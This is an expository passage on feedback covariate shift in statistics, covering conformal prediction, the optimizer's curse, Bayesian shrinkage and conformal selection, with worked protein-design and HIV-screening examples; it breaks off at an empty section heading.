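# Feedback covariate shift: calibrated predictors when an optimizer chooses the inputs

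## What does a calibrated predictor promise, and for which inputs?

Feedback covariate shift is a statistical problem that occurs when the data used to fit a model also influence which inputs the model is given next. It is common when people use machine learning to find new things. A model fitted to data (a predictor) estimates outcomes from inputs, a search procedure (an optimizer) looks for inputs that the predictor rates highly, and someone then acts on the estimate for the selected input. Statisticians have good methods for measuring how far off a predictor's estimates tend to be, but the standard methods assume that new inputs are generated in the same way as the old ones.

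Protein design is the usual example. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) starts with an engineer who has laboratory measurements of a desirable property, such as how brightly a protein fluoresces, for a set of protein sequences. She fits a predictor to these measurements, then searches for a sequence whose predicted value is higher than any of them. Say the brightest measured protein scores 2.9, and the search finds a new sequence with a predicted score of 3.4. Making and testing it costs money, so she needs to know whether she can trust the prediction. Suppose she has found the predictor well calibrated on sequences she kept out of the fitting. Whether that result helps her depends on which of two senses of "calibrated" is meant.

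### Probabilities that match frequencies

The older sense of calibration concerns yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a protein glows at all. The predictor states a probability for each input and is calibrated if these probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about one in five of the sequences given a 20% probability of glowing should glow. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, write the condition as P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X), where f(X) is the stated probability for input X and Y = 1 means the event happens. The standard check is a reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency of the event against the stated probability (*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, 2020).

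Predictors often fail this check. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the neural networks of its day were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but no longer well calibrated. Calibration on average is fairly easy to restore. One method sorts fresh labelled examples into bins by predicted probability, then replaces the predictions in each bin with the frequency observed there.

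Calibration in this sense is a weak property, though. If 3% of the sequences in a library glow, a predictor that assigns 3% to every sequence is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing one. Suppose instead that a predictor assigns 20% to a thousand sequences, half of which have a 40% chance of glowing and half no chance. About 200 of the thousand will glow, so the predictor is calibrated, but anyone who picks from the second half will get nothing. Calibration constrains only the average over all inputs that share a stated probability, and that average depends on the population of inputs. If the mix of the two halves changes, the same predictor stops being calibrated.

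### Intervals with a stated coverage

Brightness is a quantity, so the engineer would rather have a range than a probability. In the second sense of the word, a predictor is calibrated if its prediction sets (usually intervals, for a quantity) contain the true outcome at least as often as stated. The probability that the set contains the true outcome is its coverage. The user picks a miscoverage level α, the largest share of misses she will accept, and the guarantee is coverage of at least 1 − α, or 90% when α = 0.1.

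Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others began developing in the late 1990s, builds such sets around any predictor. Its most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows.

1. Fit the predictor on one part of the data and set the rest aside as calibration data.
2. For each of the n calibration examples, compute a score that says how badly the example fits the predictor. The simplest is the absolute error, the distance between the measured and the predicted value.
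3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, keep every possible outcome whose score would be no more than q. With the absolute error as score, this gives the interval from q below the prediction to q above it.

The calibration examples must not be used to fit the predictor. A flexible predictor fits the quirks of its training examples, so its errors are smaller on them than on new examples, and an interval built from its training errors would be too narrow.

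Suppose the engineer has nine calibration sequences, and the predictions of their brightness are off by 0.05, 0.11, 0.14, 0.20, 0.26, 0.31, 0.38, 0.47 and 0.62. With α = 0.1 the position is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so q is the ninth smallest (here the largest) error, 0.62. She then draws another sequence at random from the same library. The predictor gives 2.10, so her interval is 2.10 ± 0.62, or 1.48 to 2.72.

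The proof that this interval has 90% coverage uses no facts about proteins or how the predictor works. It assumes that all ten sequences, the new one and the nine whose errors she already knows, came from the same process in no special order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten, from smallest to largest. The interval misses only when the new error is the largest, which has a one in ten chance.

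The same argument works for any number n of calibration examples. The new score is equally likely to have any of n + 1 ranks, and the interval covers the truth when that rank is no higher than the position chosen in step 3. If ties never occur, the coverage is exactly that position divided by n + 1, which Angelopoulos and colleagues show is at most 1/(n + 1) above the target. The recipe uses n + 1 because using n can make the coverage too low. With twenty errors and a 90% target, using n would give the eighteenth smallest error and coverage of 18/21, or about 86%. Using n + 1 gives the nineteenth smallest and coverage of 19/21, a little over 90%. With only eight errors, the recipe requires the ninth smallest, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinitely wide.

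The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the data, including the new example, is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a finite library are too, even though each draw changes what remains for the next, so exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. The assumption places no requirements on the predictor. One that returned the same brightness for every protein would also achieve 90% coverage, but its intervals would be too wide to be useful.

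An engineer can easily break the assumption by accident, for example by choosing whichever of two predictors has the smaller average error on the calibration data. The guarantee then no longer holds, and an exercise in Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook asks students to explain why. The chosen predictor's calibration errors may be small partly by luck, which does not carry over to the next sequence.

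### Ninety per cent of what?

The guarantee is an average, and it averages over two things at once.

One is the calibration data. The one-in-ten chance holds over many repetitions in which the engineer collects a fresh set of nine calibration sequences each time. In practice she has one set, and its errors may all happen to be small. Her intervals will cover less than 80% of future sequences only when all nine errors fall among the smallest 80% of the errors that the predictor tends to make. For independent draws, the probability of that is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. So roughly one engineer in seven or eight who follows the recipe correctly gets intervals that miss more than a fifth of the time, while others get intervals that cover nearly everything. More calibration data reduces this variation. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free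 Uncertainty Quantification*, find that with 1,000 calibration examples the coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

The other average is over inputs, and no amount of calibration data removes it. Coverage averaged over both the calibration data and the inputs is called marginal coverage, while coverage at one given input is called conditional coverage. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) explain the difference with a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's ranges can be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, the sets always cover the truth for a group that makes up 90% of the population and never for the other 10%, so overall coverage is exactly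 90%.

The group for which the predictor is less reliable can be much smaller than that, which makes it much harder to notice. In a library of 10,000 sequences, for example, 9,800 might differ from a natural protein by a few mutations and 200 by many. The predictor would then have learned almost entirely from sequences with few mutations.

| Sequences | Number | Missed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
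| Few mutations | 9,800 | 810 | 91.7% |
| Many mutations | 200 | 190 | 5% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

An engineer who tests her intervals on 500 sequences drawn at random from this library will see coverage close to 90%. About ten of the sequences will be heavily mutated, and the intervals will miss nine or ten of those, but the total will still be about fifty misses, as expected at 90% coverage. A group that makes up a share δ of the inputs can have a miss rate as high as α/δ while overall coverage stays at least 1 − α. At α = 0.1, the intervals can miss every input in any group that makes up a tenth or less of the total.

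The absolute error gives every input an interval of the same width, even when some inputs are much harder to predict than others. The engineer can instead divide each error by an estimate of how large errors tend to be at that input. This produces wider intervals where the predictor is less accurate, provided that the estimate is accurate there. Alternatively, she can choose her groups beforehand and run steps 2 to 4 separately within each, which guarantees 90% coverage in every group. She then needs at least nine calibration sequences from each group to get a finite interval. Neither adjustment guarantees coverage for each individual sequence. Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee coverage at every possible input and keep its intervals narrow enough to be useful.

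For many purposes, a guarantee that holds on average is enough. If the engineer draws a few hundred more sequences at random from the same library, about nine in ten of her intervals will contain the true value, and she doesn't need to know which ones.

### The input that was not drawn at random

An optimizer chose the sequence with the predicted score of 3.4 because the predictor rated it highly, so it is not a random draw from the library. The recipe still returns an interval, from 2.78 to 4.02, because its arithmetic doesn't depend on where an input came from, but the proof of coverage does. If the optimizer favours heavily mutated sequences, the coverage that matters to her is the 5% in the second row of the table. The 90% in the last row is correct, but it describes a different population.

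The rank argument can fail badly when errors tend to be larger on designed sequences than on the calibration data. Suppose the nine calibration errors follow an exponential distribution (many small errors, a few large ones), and the error on the designed sequence follows an exponential distribution with three times the mean. The chance that the new error exceeds all nine others is then about 42% instead of 10%, so a nominal 90% interval covers the truth about 58% of the time.

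Losses of this size also occur in real data when nobody is optimizing the inputs. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested 12 methods for producing 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets. When they drew the test cases at random from the same source as the calibration data, the conformal methods achieved at least 94.6% coverage on every dataset. They then tested the predictors outside their training conditions, for instance by training on concrete at most 28 days old and predicting the strength of older concrete. Average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return an interval.

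A Bayesian predictor's stated uncertainty about a protein follows from a prior and the data, and does not depend on how someone found the protein. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) contrasts this with a conformal interval that allows for the shift, which does depend on the distribution the design came from and is generally narrower when that distribution is close to the training data. The Bayesian interval's independence from the search is not evidence that it is right, because its accuracy depends on the prior and the model. Fannjiang and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to get practically meaningful guarantees for such uncertainties.

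The engineer's own measurements determined which sequence the optimizer chose, whereas the age of the concrete in the benchmark had nothing to do with anyone's predictor. If the laboratory noise had been different, she would have fitted a slightly different predictor, and the optimizer would have chosen another sequence. The designed input therefore comes from a new distribution and also depends on the training data, although the relationship between a sequence and its brightness stays the same. Fannjiang and colleagues named this combination feedback covariate shift. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) observe in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that letting an AI model choose its own next data point is enough to cause it.

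## Why does the best-looking option tend to disappoint?

The best-looking option can disappoint even when the optimizer stays among familiar inputs. Suppose the engineer draws thirty sequences at random from her library, measures each one's brightness once, and picks the one with the highest reading. Her assay is noisy but unbiased, meaning that many readings of the same protein would average out to its true brightness. If she measures the winner again, the new reading will probably be lower. The winner is probably a bright protein, but noise probably also raised its first reading, and the noise in the second reading will be independent of the noise in the first.

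*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The paper was written for decision analysts, who estimate the value of each option open to a company and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Over many such decisions, the chosen options turn out worse on average than their estimates, even when every estimate is unbiased. The winner's curse in auctions is similar, because the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value.

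### The proof

Let μ₁, …, μₙ be the true values of n options and V₁, …, Vₙ their estimates. The estimates are unbiased in the sense that, whatever the true values are, E[Vᵢ | μ₁, …, μₙ] = μᵢ for every option. Let s be the selected option, the one with the highest estimate, and let b be the option that is truly best. Then

V_s − μ_s ≥ V_b − μ_s ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The left inequality holds because no estimate is higher than V_s, and the right one because no true value is higher than μ_b. The true values alone determine which option is b, so V_b is an unbiased estimate of μ_b, and the right-hand side averages to zero over the errors in the estimates. The left-hand side therefore averages to at least zero, so the expected true value of the selected option is at most its expected estimate.

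The same step would fail for V_s, because the errors affect which option s is. The inequality is strict whenever some other option might get a higher estimate than the best one. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent.

### How large the disappointment is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options have exactly equal value and their estimates have independent normal errors. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. This expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It keeps growing as options are added, but more slowly, reaching about 2.5 with 100 options and about 3.9 with 10,000.

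Disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values, since even perfect estimates could not separate them. If one option is far better than the rest, the analyst will nearly always choose it, and its estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler simulated three evenly spaced options, but an error made disappointment seem to shrink much too quickly as the gaps widened, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures. With a gap of one standard deviation between neighbouring options, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 originally reported. It falls to 0.21 at a gap of two and 0.07 at a gap of three. At a gap of one, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, so a procedure can usually make the right choice and still overestimate the value of what it chooses.

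Choosing the option with the highest estimate adds bias only when the errors differ between options. Suppose two equally good options each have an estimate that is too high or too low by one unit, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher of the two overstates the value by half a unit on average. If the errors are always the same, choosing the higher estimate adds no bias. Similarly, an assay that reads 0.2 too high for every protein would mislead the engineer as much about a protein picked at random as about the one with the highest reading.

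### What happens to a 90% bound

Someone who knows that estimates are uncertain may prefer to act on a lower bound. If errors are normal, there is a 90% chance that the true value exceeds the estimate minus 1.28 standard deviations. Suppose ten equally good options have independent errors, and each has such a bound. The top-rated option is the one with the largest error, so its bound holds only if all ten errors are below 1.28 standard deviations. The probability of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

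Each of the ten bounds holds 90% of the time, so on average nine of them hold. But whenever any of them fails, the bound of the top-rated option fails too. An auditor who checked all ten bounds in many such problems would find 90% coverage, while a decision-maker who acted only on the top-rated option would find 35%. A two-sided 90% interval covers the top-rated option more often, about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), because each estimate has only a 5% chance of being too high by more than the interval allows. No input in this example is unfamiliar, and the error distribution is exactly what the analyst believes it to be, so selection causes the whole loss of coverage.

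One fix, called a Bonferroni correction, is to lower every bound enough that all of them probably hold at once. With ten options, if each bound has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that any of them fails is at most 10%, however the errors are related. This moves each bound from 1.28 to 2.33 standard deviations below the estimate. With 10,000 options, the same guarantee would require 99.999% confidence for each bound, or 4.26 standard deviations, and a split conformal interval at that level is finite only with at least 99,999 calibration examples. In large pools it is usually better to correct the estimates, or to give a guarantee only for the options selected.

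### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. Before choosing, the analyst combines each estimate with a prior distribution for the true values and ranks the options by the resulting posterior means.

The normal case takes only a few lines. Suppose the true brightness μ of sequences in the library follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and a reading V of any sequence has normal noise with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of μ is proportional to the prior density times the probability density of the reading:

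exp( −(μ − m)²/2τ² − (V − μ)²/2σ² ).

The exponent is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is also normal. Its mean lies where the exponent is largest, at the μ that satisfies (μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ². Solving this gives

posterior mean = m + k(V − m), with k = τ²/(τ² + σ²),

and the posterior variance is kσ². The estimate keeps only a fraction k of the reading's distance from the prior mean. That is why statisticians say the method shrinks estimates.

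Suppose the library has mean brightness 2.0 with τ = 0.3, and the assay noise is σ = 0.4. Then k = 0.09/0.25 = 0.36. The highest of thirty readings will be about 3.0 on average, and a reading of 3.0 shrinks to 2.0 + 0.36 × 1.0 = 2.36, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.24. On this estimate, assay noise accounts for nearly two thirds of the winner's apparent lead over the average sequence.

Shrinkage can also change which option ranks first. A sequence with a reading of 2.6 from a precise assay (σ = 0.1) has k = 0.9 and a posterior mean of 2.54, so it ranks above the sequence with the noisy reading of 3.0. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) includes a short proof that choosing by correct posterior means is, on average, at least as good as choosing by the raw estimates.

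### Why a correct posterior needs no further correction

The formula for the posterior mean contains no term for the number of options, although the curse grows with that number. No such term is needed because the selection depends only on the readings. Once the engineer has seen all thirty, the winner s is fixed, and its expected true value given those readings is its posterior mean. The difference between the true value and the posterior mean therefore averages zero for every possible set of readings, and so averages zero overall.

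The estimates in Smith and Winkler's theorem are unbiased given the true values, which the engineer doesn't know. She chooses using the readings, and the posterior means are unbiased given those. The statistician Philip Dawid wrote in 1994 that for a Bayesian "no further adjustment for selection is required" (quoted in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, 2020). The other options matter only as evidence about the prior. In an example by Stephen Senn, summarised in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008), a drug's posterior depends on the number of related compounds and their average result, but not on whether the drug's own result was the highest.

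Shrinkage removes the curse on average over true values drawn from the prior. This holds even with a very wide prior, where k is close to 1 and the posterior means are almost the same as the raw readings. True values drawn from such a prior lie far apart compared with the noise, so the best option nearly always wins, and its raw reading is barely inflated by selection. The correction isn't guaranteed to work for any one batch. If all thirty sequences happen to have a brightness of exactly 2.0, the winner's shrunken estimate will still be too high.

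The same logic applies to a fitted predictor. Suppose that library sequences with a predicted brightness of 3.0 have an average brightness of 3.0, and likewise for every other prediction. The predictor then behaves like a posterior mean, and the sequence with the highest prediction in a random pool will, on average, be as bright as predicted. This requires predictions to match the average brightness at the top of the range, where there are the fewest examples to check them against.

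### When the prior or the noise is wrong

All of this requires the right prior and the right error variance. The table shows what happens when the engineer, with a reading of 3.0, assumes values other than the true τ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4.

| Assumed spread τ | Assumed noise σ | Estimate | 90% lower bound | Bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (correct) | 0.4 (correct) | 2.36 | 2.05 | 90% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.69 | 2.27 | 65% |
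| 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.69 | 2.48 | 31% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 2.12 | 1.94 | 96% |
| No shrinkage | 0.4 | 3.00 | 2.49 | 30% |

Doubling the spread gives the same estimate as halving the noise, because k depends only on the ratio of the two. Halving the noise is much worse for the bound, because the engineer also believes her estimate is more precise than it is. Her bound then holds hardly more often than it would with no shrinkage. If her prior is too narrow, the sequences she chooses tend to turn out better than she estimated, but she may reject others that would have been worth making.

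Ben-Haim (2019) objects in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that someone has to supply these distributions. The engineer can use repeated readings of a single protein to estimate σ. The variance of readings across different proteins estimates τ² + σ², here 0.25, and subtracting σ² = 0.16 leaves τ² = 0.09. With only thirty readings this is a rough estimate, and a normal curve may fit badly if a few sequences are exceptionally bright. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) deals with effects measured in many separate experiments. It adds a shrinkage factor for each experiment to the one they share, so that the prior can have heavy tails and a truly exceptional result need not shrink as much. This relaxes the assumption of a normal prior, but the model could still be wrong.

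### Limiting the share of false picks

Conformal methods need no prior because they rely on exchangeability. However, the usual conformal sets do not ensure a low error rate among the selected candidates. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) shows this on a dataset of 41,127 compounds screened for activity against HIV, of which only about 3% are active. Jin and Candès built 90% prediction sets that could be either "active" or the uninformative "active or inactive", then picked every compound whose set was "active". About 80% of the picks were inactive. When they raised the coverage to 99%, more than 35% of the picks were still inactive.

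The sets had the promised coverage. A set that contains both answers can't miss, so all the misses were among compounds the chemist would pick. Roughly 100 of every 1,000 compounds had the set "active", and about 80 of those were inactive. The miss rate for the whole collection was therefore about 8%, within the 10% that a 90% guarantee allows.

Jin and Candès's method, conformal selection, limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of picks that are false. For the engineer, a false pick could be a sequence whose brightness is no higher than some threshold c.

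1. For each of the n calibration sequences, compute how far the predictor overshot, which is the predicted minus the measured brightness.
2. For each of the m candidates, compute its margin, which is the predicted brightness minus c.
3. Count the calibration sequences on which the predictor overshot by more than the candidate's margin. Add one and divide by n + 1. The result is the candidate's p-value, which is small when a typical overshoot could not explain the margin.
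4. Choose the allowed share of false picks, q. Find the largest k for which at least k candidates have p-values no greater than qk/m, and pick those candidates.

Step 4 is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once. Suppose there are ten candidates, q = 0.2, and the smallest p-values are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.12, with the rest much larger. If the engineer picks the four candidates with p-values up to 0.07, she should expect at most about 10 × 0.07 = 0.7 false picks, or 17.5% of the four. Adding the fifth would raise that limit to 1.2 false picks, or 24% of the five, which is above q, so she stops at four.

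The p-values work because of the same rank argument that supports conformal intervals. If a candidate is no brighter than c, the predictor overestimated its brightness by at least its margin. Its p-value is therefore at least as large as the one she would have computed from its true brightness, and that second p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. So the probability that a candidate is no brighter than c and has a p-value of at most t is no more than t.

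On the HIV data, Jin and Candès trained a small neural network on 60% of the compounds, calibrated on 20%, and selected from the remaining 20% (about 8,200 compounds). The results are averages over 100 random splits.

| Allowed share of false picks | Actual share | Compounds picked | Active compounds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 26.5 | 7.9% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 64.2 | 17.4% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 240 | 41.0% |

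The false picks stayed just under the limit each time, but at the 10% level the method missed more than nine in ten of the active compounds. A better predictor would find more of them. *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025) attributes some of the misses to how the method combines p-values.

The guarantee applies to the list as a whole, not to the top candidate individually. The fraction of false picks in any one list may exceed q, and an empty list counts as having none. Jin and Candès require the calibration compounds and the candidates to be exchangeable, and they warn that this can fail in practice, for instance if chemists favored certain kinds of compound when choosing what to screen. The threshold c also must not depend on the calibration data.

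### Intervals for the options selected

An engineer who wants to know how bright her picks are needs more than a list of probable successes. She needs intervals that contain the true brightness with probability at least 1 − α, given that the rule selected the candidate. In *Confidence on the Focal*, Jin and Ren (2024) construct such intervals for almost any selection rule.

Jin and Ren calibrate only on examples that the rule would have treated in the same way as the selected candidate. To find them, the engineer swaps the candidate with each calibration example in turn and reruns the selection rule. If the rule now selects the calibration example in the candidate's place, that example joins the reference set. Given the selection, the candidate and the members of the reference set are exchangeable, so the engineer can apply ordinary split conformal prediction using only the reference set's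 scores. When the rule selects the K candidates with the highest predictions, the reference set consists of the calibration examples whose predictions exceed the highest prediction among the unselected candidates.

Selecting fewer candidates requires more calibration data. Suppose the engineer has 1,000 calibration sequences and 1,000 candidates from the same library. If she selects the top twenty, the reference set will have about 21 members, enough for a 90% interval. If she selects only the top one, it will have about two. A 90% interval requires nine, so hers would usually be infinitely wide. She would need four or five times as many calibration sequences as candidates to say anything useful about the top candidate alone.

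Jin and Ren's experiments show that selection doesn't always lower coverage. On the HIV data, ordinary conformal sets covered the compounds with the highest predictions too often with one score and too rarely with another. In a test of how strongly drugs bind to their targets, ordinary intervals for the most promising pairs missed far more often than stated. Coverage was also too low for predictions of how long patients would stay in intensive care when Jin and Ren kept only patients whose intervals were at most five days wide, as a hospital might if it treated short intervals as a sign of confidence. Coverage with their corrected intervals stayed close to the stated level in these tests, usually because the intervals were wider.

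*Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) uses a related guarantee, which limits the expected share of selected intervals that miss the true value. This guarantee suits long lists better than single choices. Jin and Ren point out that if there is only one candidate, any ordinary 90% interval already satisfies it, because an unselected candidate counts as no error.

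Jin and Ren's theorem allows very complicated selection rules, even ones that use the calibration outcomes, as long as the order of the calibration examples doesn't affect the selection. But the candidates must be exchangeable with the calibration examples before selection. The method corrects for choosing from a pool and does not cover an optimizer that generates new sequences.

### Checking the winner with separate data

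The simplest remedy is to measure the selected sequence again and report only the second reading. The noise in that reading did not affect the choice, so the reading is unbiased even for the selected sequence. Data scientists do the same when they choose a model on one part of their data and evaluate it on another.

A second predictor fitted to separate data can replace the second measurement of the winner only if that predictor is unbiased for the inputs that the optimizer selected. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that used a fitted model to improve a decision and then estimated the improvement. All but two based the estimate on a model's predictions of what would have happened, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the decisions.

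Bastani and colleagues simulated a realistic programme for assigning refugees to cities, in which no assignment could lead to more employment than a random one. A published matching method still appeared to raise employment by around 60%, within the 22–75% range reported in studies of real data. Bastani and colleagues also proved that the false gains can be arbitrarily large even when the model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, past assignments were random, and a second model fitted to separate data evaluates the new assignments. Modern predictors are deliberately kept from following their training data too closely, which leaves small systematic errors. These errors do little harm on past assignments but can be large on the assignments an optimizer selects, and a second model fitted in the same way will tend to share them.

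## What is feedback covariate shift?

Covariate shift occurs when new inputs (covariates) come from a different distribution than past ones, while the relationship between input and outcome stays the same. In feedback covariate shift, the new distribution also depends on the predictor's training data.

### The definition

Fannjiang and colleagues define feedback covariate shift by three steps that generate the data.

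1. Draw the training examples independently from a single distribution. Each input X follows P(X), and its outcome Y follows a law P(Y | X) that nature sets.
2. The training examples, D, determine a new distribution of inputs, the design distribution P̃_D.
3. Draw the test input from P̃_D, and its outcome from the same law P(Y | X) as before.

Step 2 covers everything between the engineer's measurements and the proposed sequence, including fitting the predictor and the search. One simple design distribution gives each sequence x a probability proportional to exp(λ f_D(x)), where f_D is the predictor fitted to D. The inverse temperature λ sets how strongly the optimizer favours high predictions. At λ = 0, all sequences are equally likely. At λ = 2, a sequence with a predicted brightness of 3.4 is 2.7 times as likely as one with 2.9, and at λ = 6 it is 20 times as likely.

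Almost any search procedure fits this definition, even one whose proposals change completely after a tiny change in the data. The order of the training examples must not matter, though, which rules out a predictor that gives extra weight to the latest measurements. Step 1 is harder to satisfy. Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, point out that even large existing datasets may not consist of independent draws. A laboratory's archive, for instance, may include sequences made because earlier results looked promising.

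### From exchangeable data to repeated feedback

Prinster and colleagues place feedback covariate shift in a series of four cases, each allowing a wider range of shifts than the one before.

| Case | Where new inputs come from | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchangeable data | The same process as past inputs | The distribution of inputs and the law P(Y \| X) | Another random sequence from the library |
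| Standard covariate shift | A different distribution, fixed independently of the data | The law P(Y \| X) | Sequences from a second library, ordered before any measurements |
| One-step feedback covariate shift | A distribution that depends on the training data | The law P(Y \| X) | A sequence found by searching a predictor fitted to the first batch |
| Multistep feedback covariate shift | A new distribution in each round, dependent on all earlier data | The law P(Y \| X) | Ten rounds of proposing a sequence, measuring it and refitting the predictor |

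In the multistep case, the engineer starts with n independent examples, and her proposal in round t may depend on all n + t − 1 examples collected so far. With only one round, this is one-step feedback. If the distribution in that round does not depend on the data, it is standard covariate shift.

Multistep feedback is common in practice, for example in active learning, where a model selects the data points whose labels it is expected to learn most from. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies the idea of multistep feedback to training an agent's policy, which determines the agent's actions and therefore the data it produces.

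### Redrawing the training data

The engineer could have measured a different random sample from her library and fit a new predictor. The distribution of her test sequences would be the same if they came from a second library that she had ordered beforehand. But if an optimizer chose them, the distribution would change, because the optimizer would search the new predictor and tend to find sequences whose values that predictor overestimates.

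For example, a library might contain only two proteins, A and B, in equal numbers, both with a true brightness of 2.0. The predictor assigns each protein the average of its readings, and the optimizer proposes the one with the higher average. If the sample includes four readings of each protein and the assay noise is 0.4, each average has a standard error of 0.2, and the higher one overstates the true brightness by 0.11 on average.

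In each repetition of the whole experiment, the design distribution puts all its probability on the protein with the luckier readings. Over many repetitions, the optimizer proposes A half the time and B half the time, which matches their proportions in the library, so the pooled proposals show no shift in the inputs.

The feedback is weaker when a single training example has little influence on the design distribution. Suppose replacing one example raises the prediction for one sequence by 0.1 and leaves the other predictions unchanged. Under the exponential rule above, that sequence's probability relative to any other's rises by 22% at λ = 2 and by 82% at λ = 6. Fannjiang and colleagues found in experiments that treating the problem as standard covariate shift came closer to the exact treatment with more training data, a lower λ or a simpler predictor.

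Feedback also makes it hard to train the predictor to be accurate on the design distribution, because the engineer doesn't know that distribution until she has the predictor. *Is novelty predictable?* calls this a chicken-and-egg dilemma.

### Calibration data that the optimizer never saw

Suppose the engineer sets aside a random part of her data before fitting, and neither the predictor nor the optimizer uses it. Once the training data T are fixed, the predictor is fixed as well, and so is the design distribution P̃_T. Given T, the joint probability of the m calibration examples and the test example is

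P(X₁) P(Y₁ | X₁) × … × P(X_m) P(Y_m | X_m) × P̃_T(X_test) P(Y_test | X_test).

The test example is independent of the calibration examples and differs from them only in its input distribution, which is standard covariate shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives valid intervals for this case if we know the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely each input is under the new distribution than under the old one. The argument works for every training set T, so the coverage also holds on average over them.

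In the two-protein library, suppose the training readings average 2.2 for A and 1.9 for B, so the optimizer proposes A. Fresh readings of A will average 2.0, so the prediction is about 0.2 too high. Fresh readings of B don't measure that error, so the engineer has to give the readings of A more weight. Holding data out removes the dependence, but the proposed inputs still come from a different distribution, so an unweighted interval has no guarantee.

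The feedback returns if the calibration data influence the proposal in any way. For example, an engineer might try several values of λ, compare the resulting intervals and keep the λ she likes best. Her proposal then depends on the calibration data, so a guarantee for a λ fixed in advance no longer applies. Holding data out also leaves fewer examples for fitting, and Fannjiang and colleagues think many protein design problems have too few to spare.

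### An optimizer that returns only its top choice

Many optimizers choose sequences deterministically instead of drawing them from a distribution. Picking the top-rated proteins in every experimental round is widespread, according to *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering*. *Is novelty predictable?* describes a simple search that starts from one sequence, keeps the single mutation with the best prediction, and repeats. With the same data and starting point, this search always returns the same sequence, so the design distribution gives that sequence a probability of 1.

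This still fits the three steps but leaves no usable likelihood ratio. If the inputs are continuous, such as the temperature of a reaction, the chance that a past input exactly equals the selected one is zero, so computing the ratio would require dividing by zero. The coverage theorem of Fannjiang and colleagues excludes this case by requiring that the design distribution give zero probability to any set of inputs that had zero probability in the past. *KMM-CP* (2026) states the same condition for standard covariate shift.

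With a finite number of sequences, the ratio exists but is little help. If past sequences were drawn uniformly from 8,192 possibilities, the ratio is 8,192 for the selected sequence and 0 for all others, so calibration examples of other sequences get zero weight. To get a finite 90% interval, the engineer would need at least nine calibration readings of the selected sequence, which would make the predictor mostly unnecessary.

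She can avoid the problem by adding randomness, for example by sampling with a moderate λ. She could also run the search many times from random starting sequences to estimate how often it ends at each result. Stanton and colleagues treat an optimizer that maximizes a(x) as if it drew x with probability proportional to exp(a(x)). The resulting guarantee applies to random draws from that distribution, and the actual maximum may do worse.

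### A choice from a pool

An optimizer that picks the top-rated sequence from a random pool seems to raise the same difficulty, but here the likelihood ratio is well behaved. Suppose the engineer draws 1,000 candidates from her library independently of the training data. Let F(x) be the share of the library with a lower prediction than x, and assume no ties. A sequence x wins if it is in the pool and the other 999 candidates all have lower predictions, so the ratio is

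1,000 × F(x)⁹⁹⁹.

The ratio is about 368 for a sequence that outranks 99.9% of the library, 0.04 for one that outranks 99%, and never more than 1,000. This calculation averages over all the pools she might have drawn. If she treats her 1,000 candidates as given, the winner is again a single fixed sequence, and the ratio is as useless as before.

Stanton and colleagues remark that merely ranking candidates that are exchangeable with the data requires no correction for covariate shift. This is true for the pool as a whole, but not for the candidate that ranks first.

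### Predictions that change the outcome

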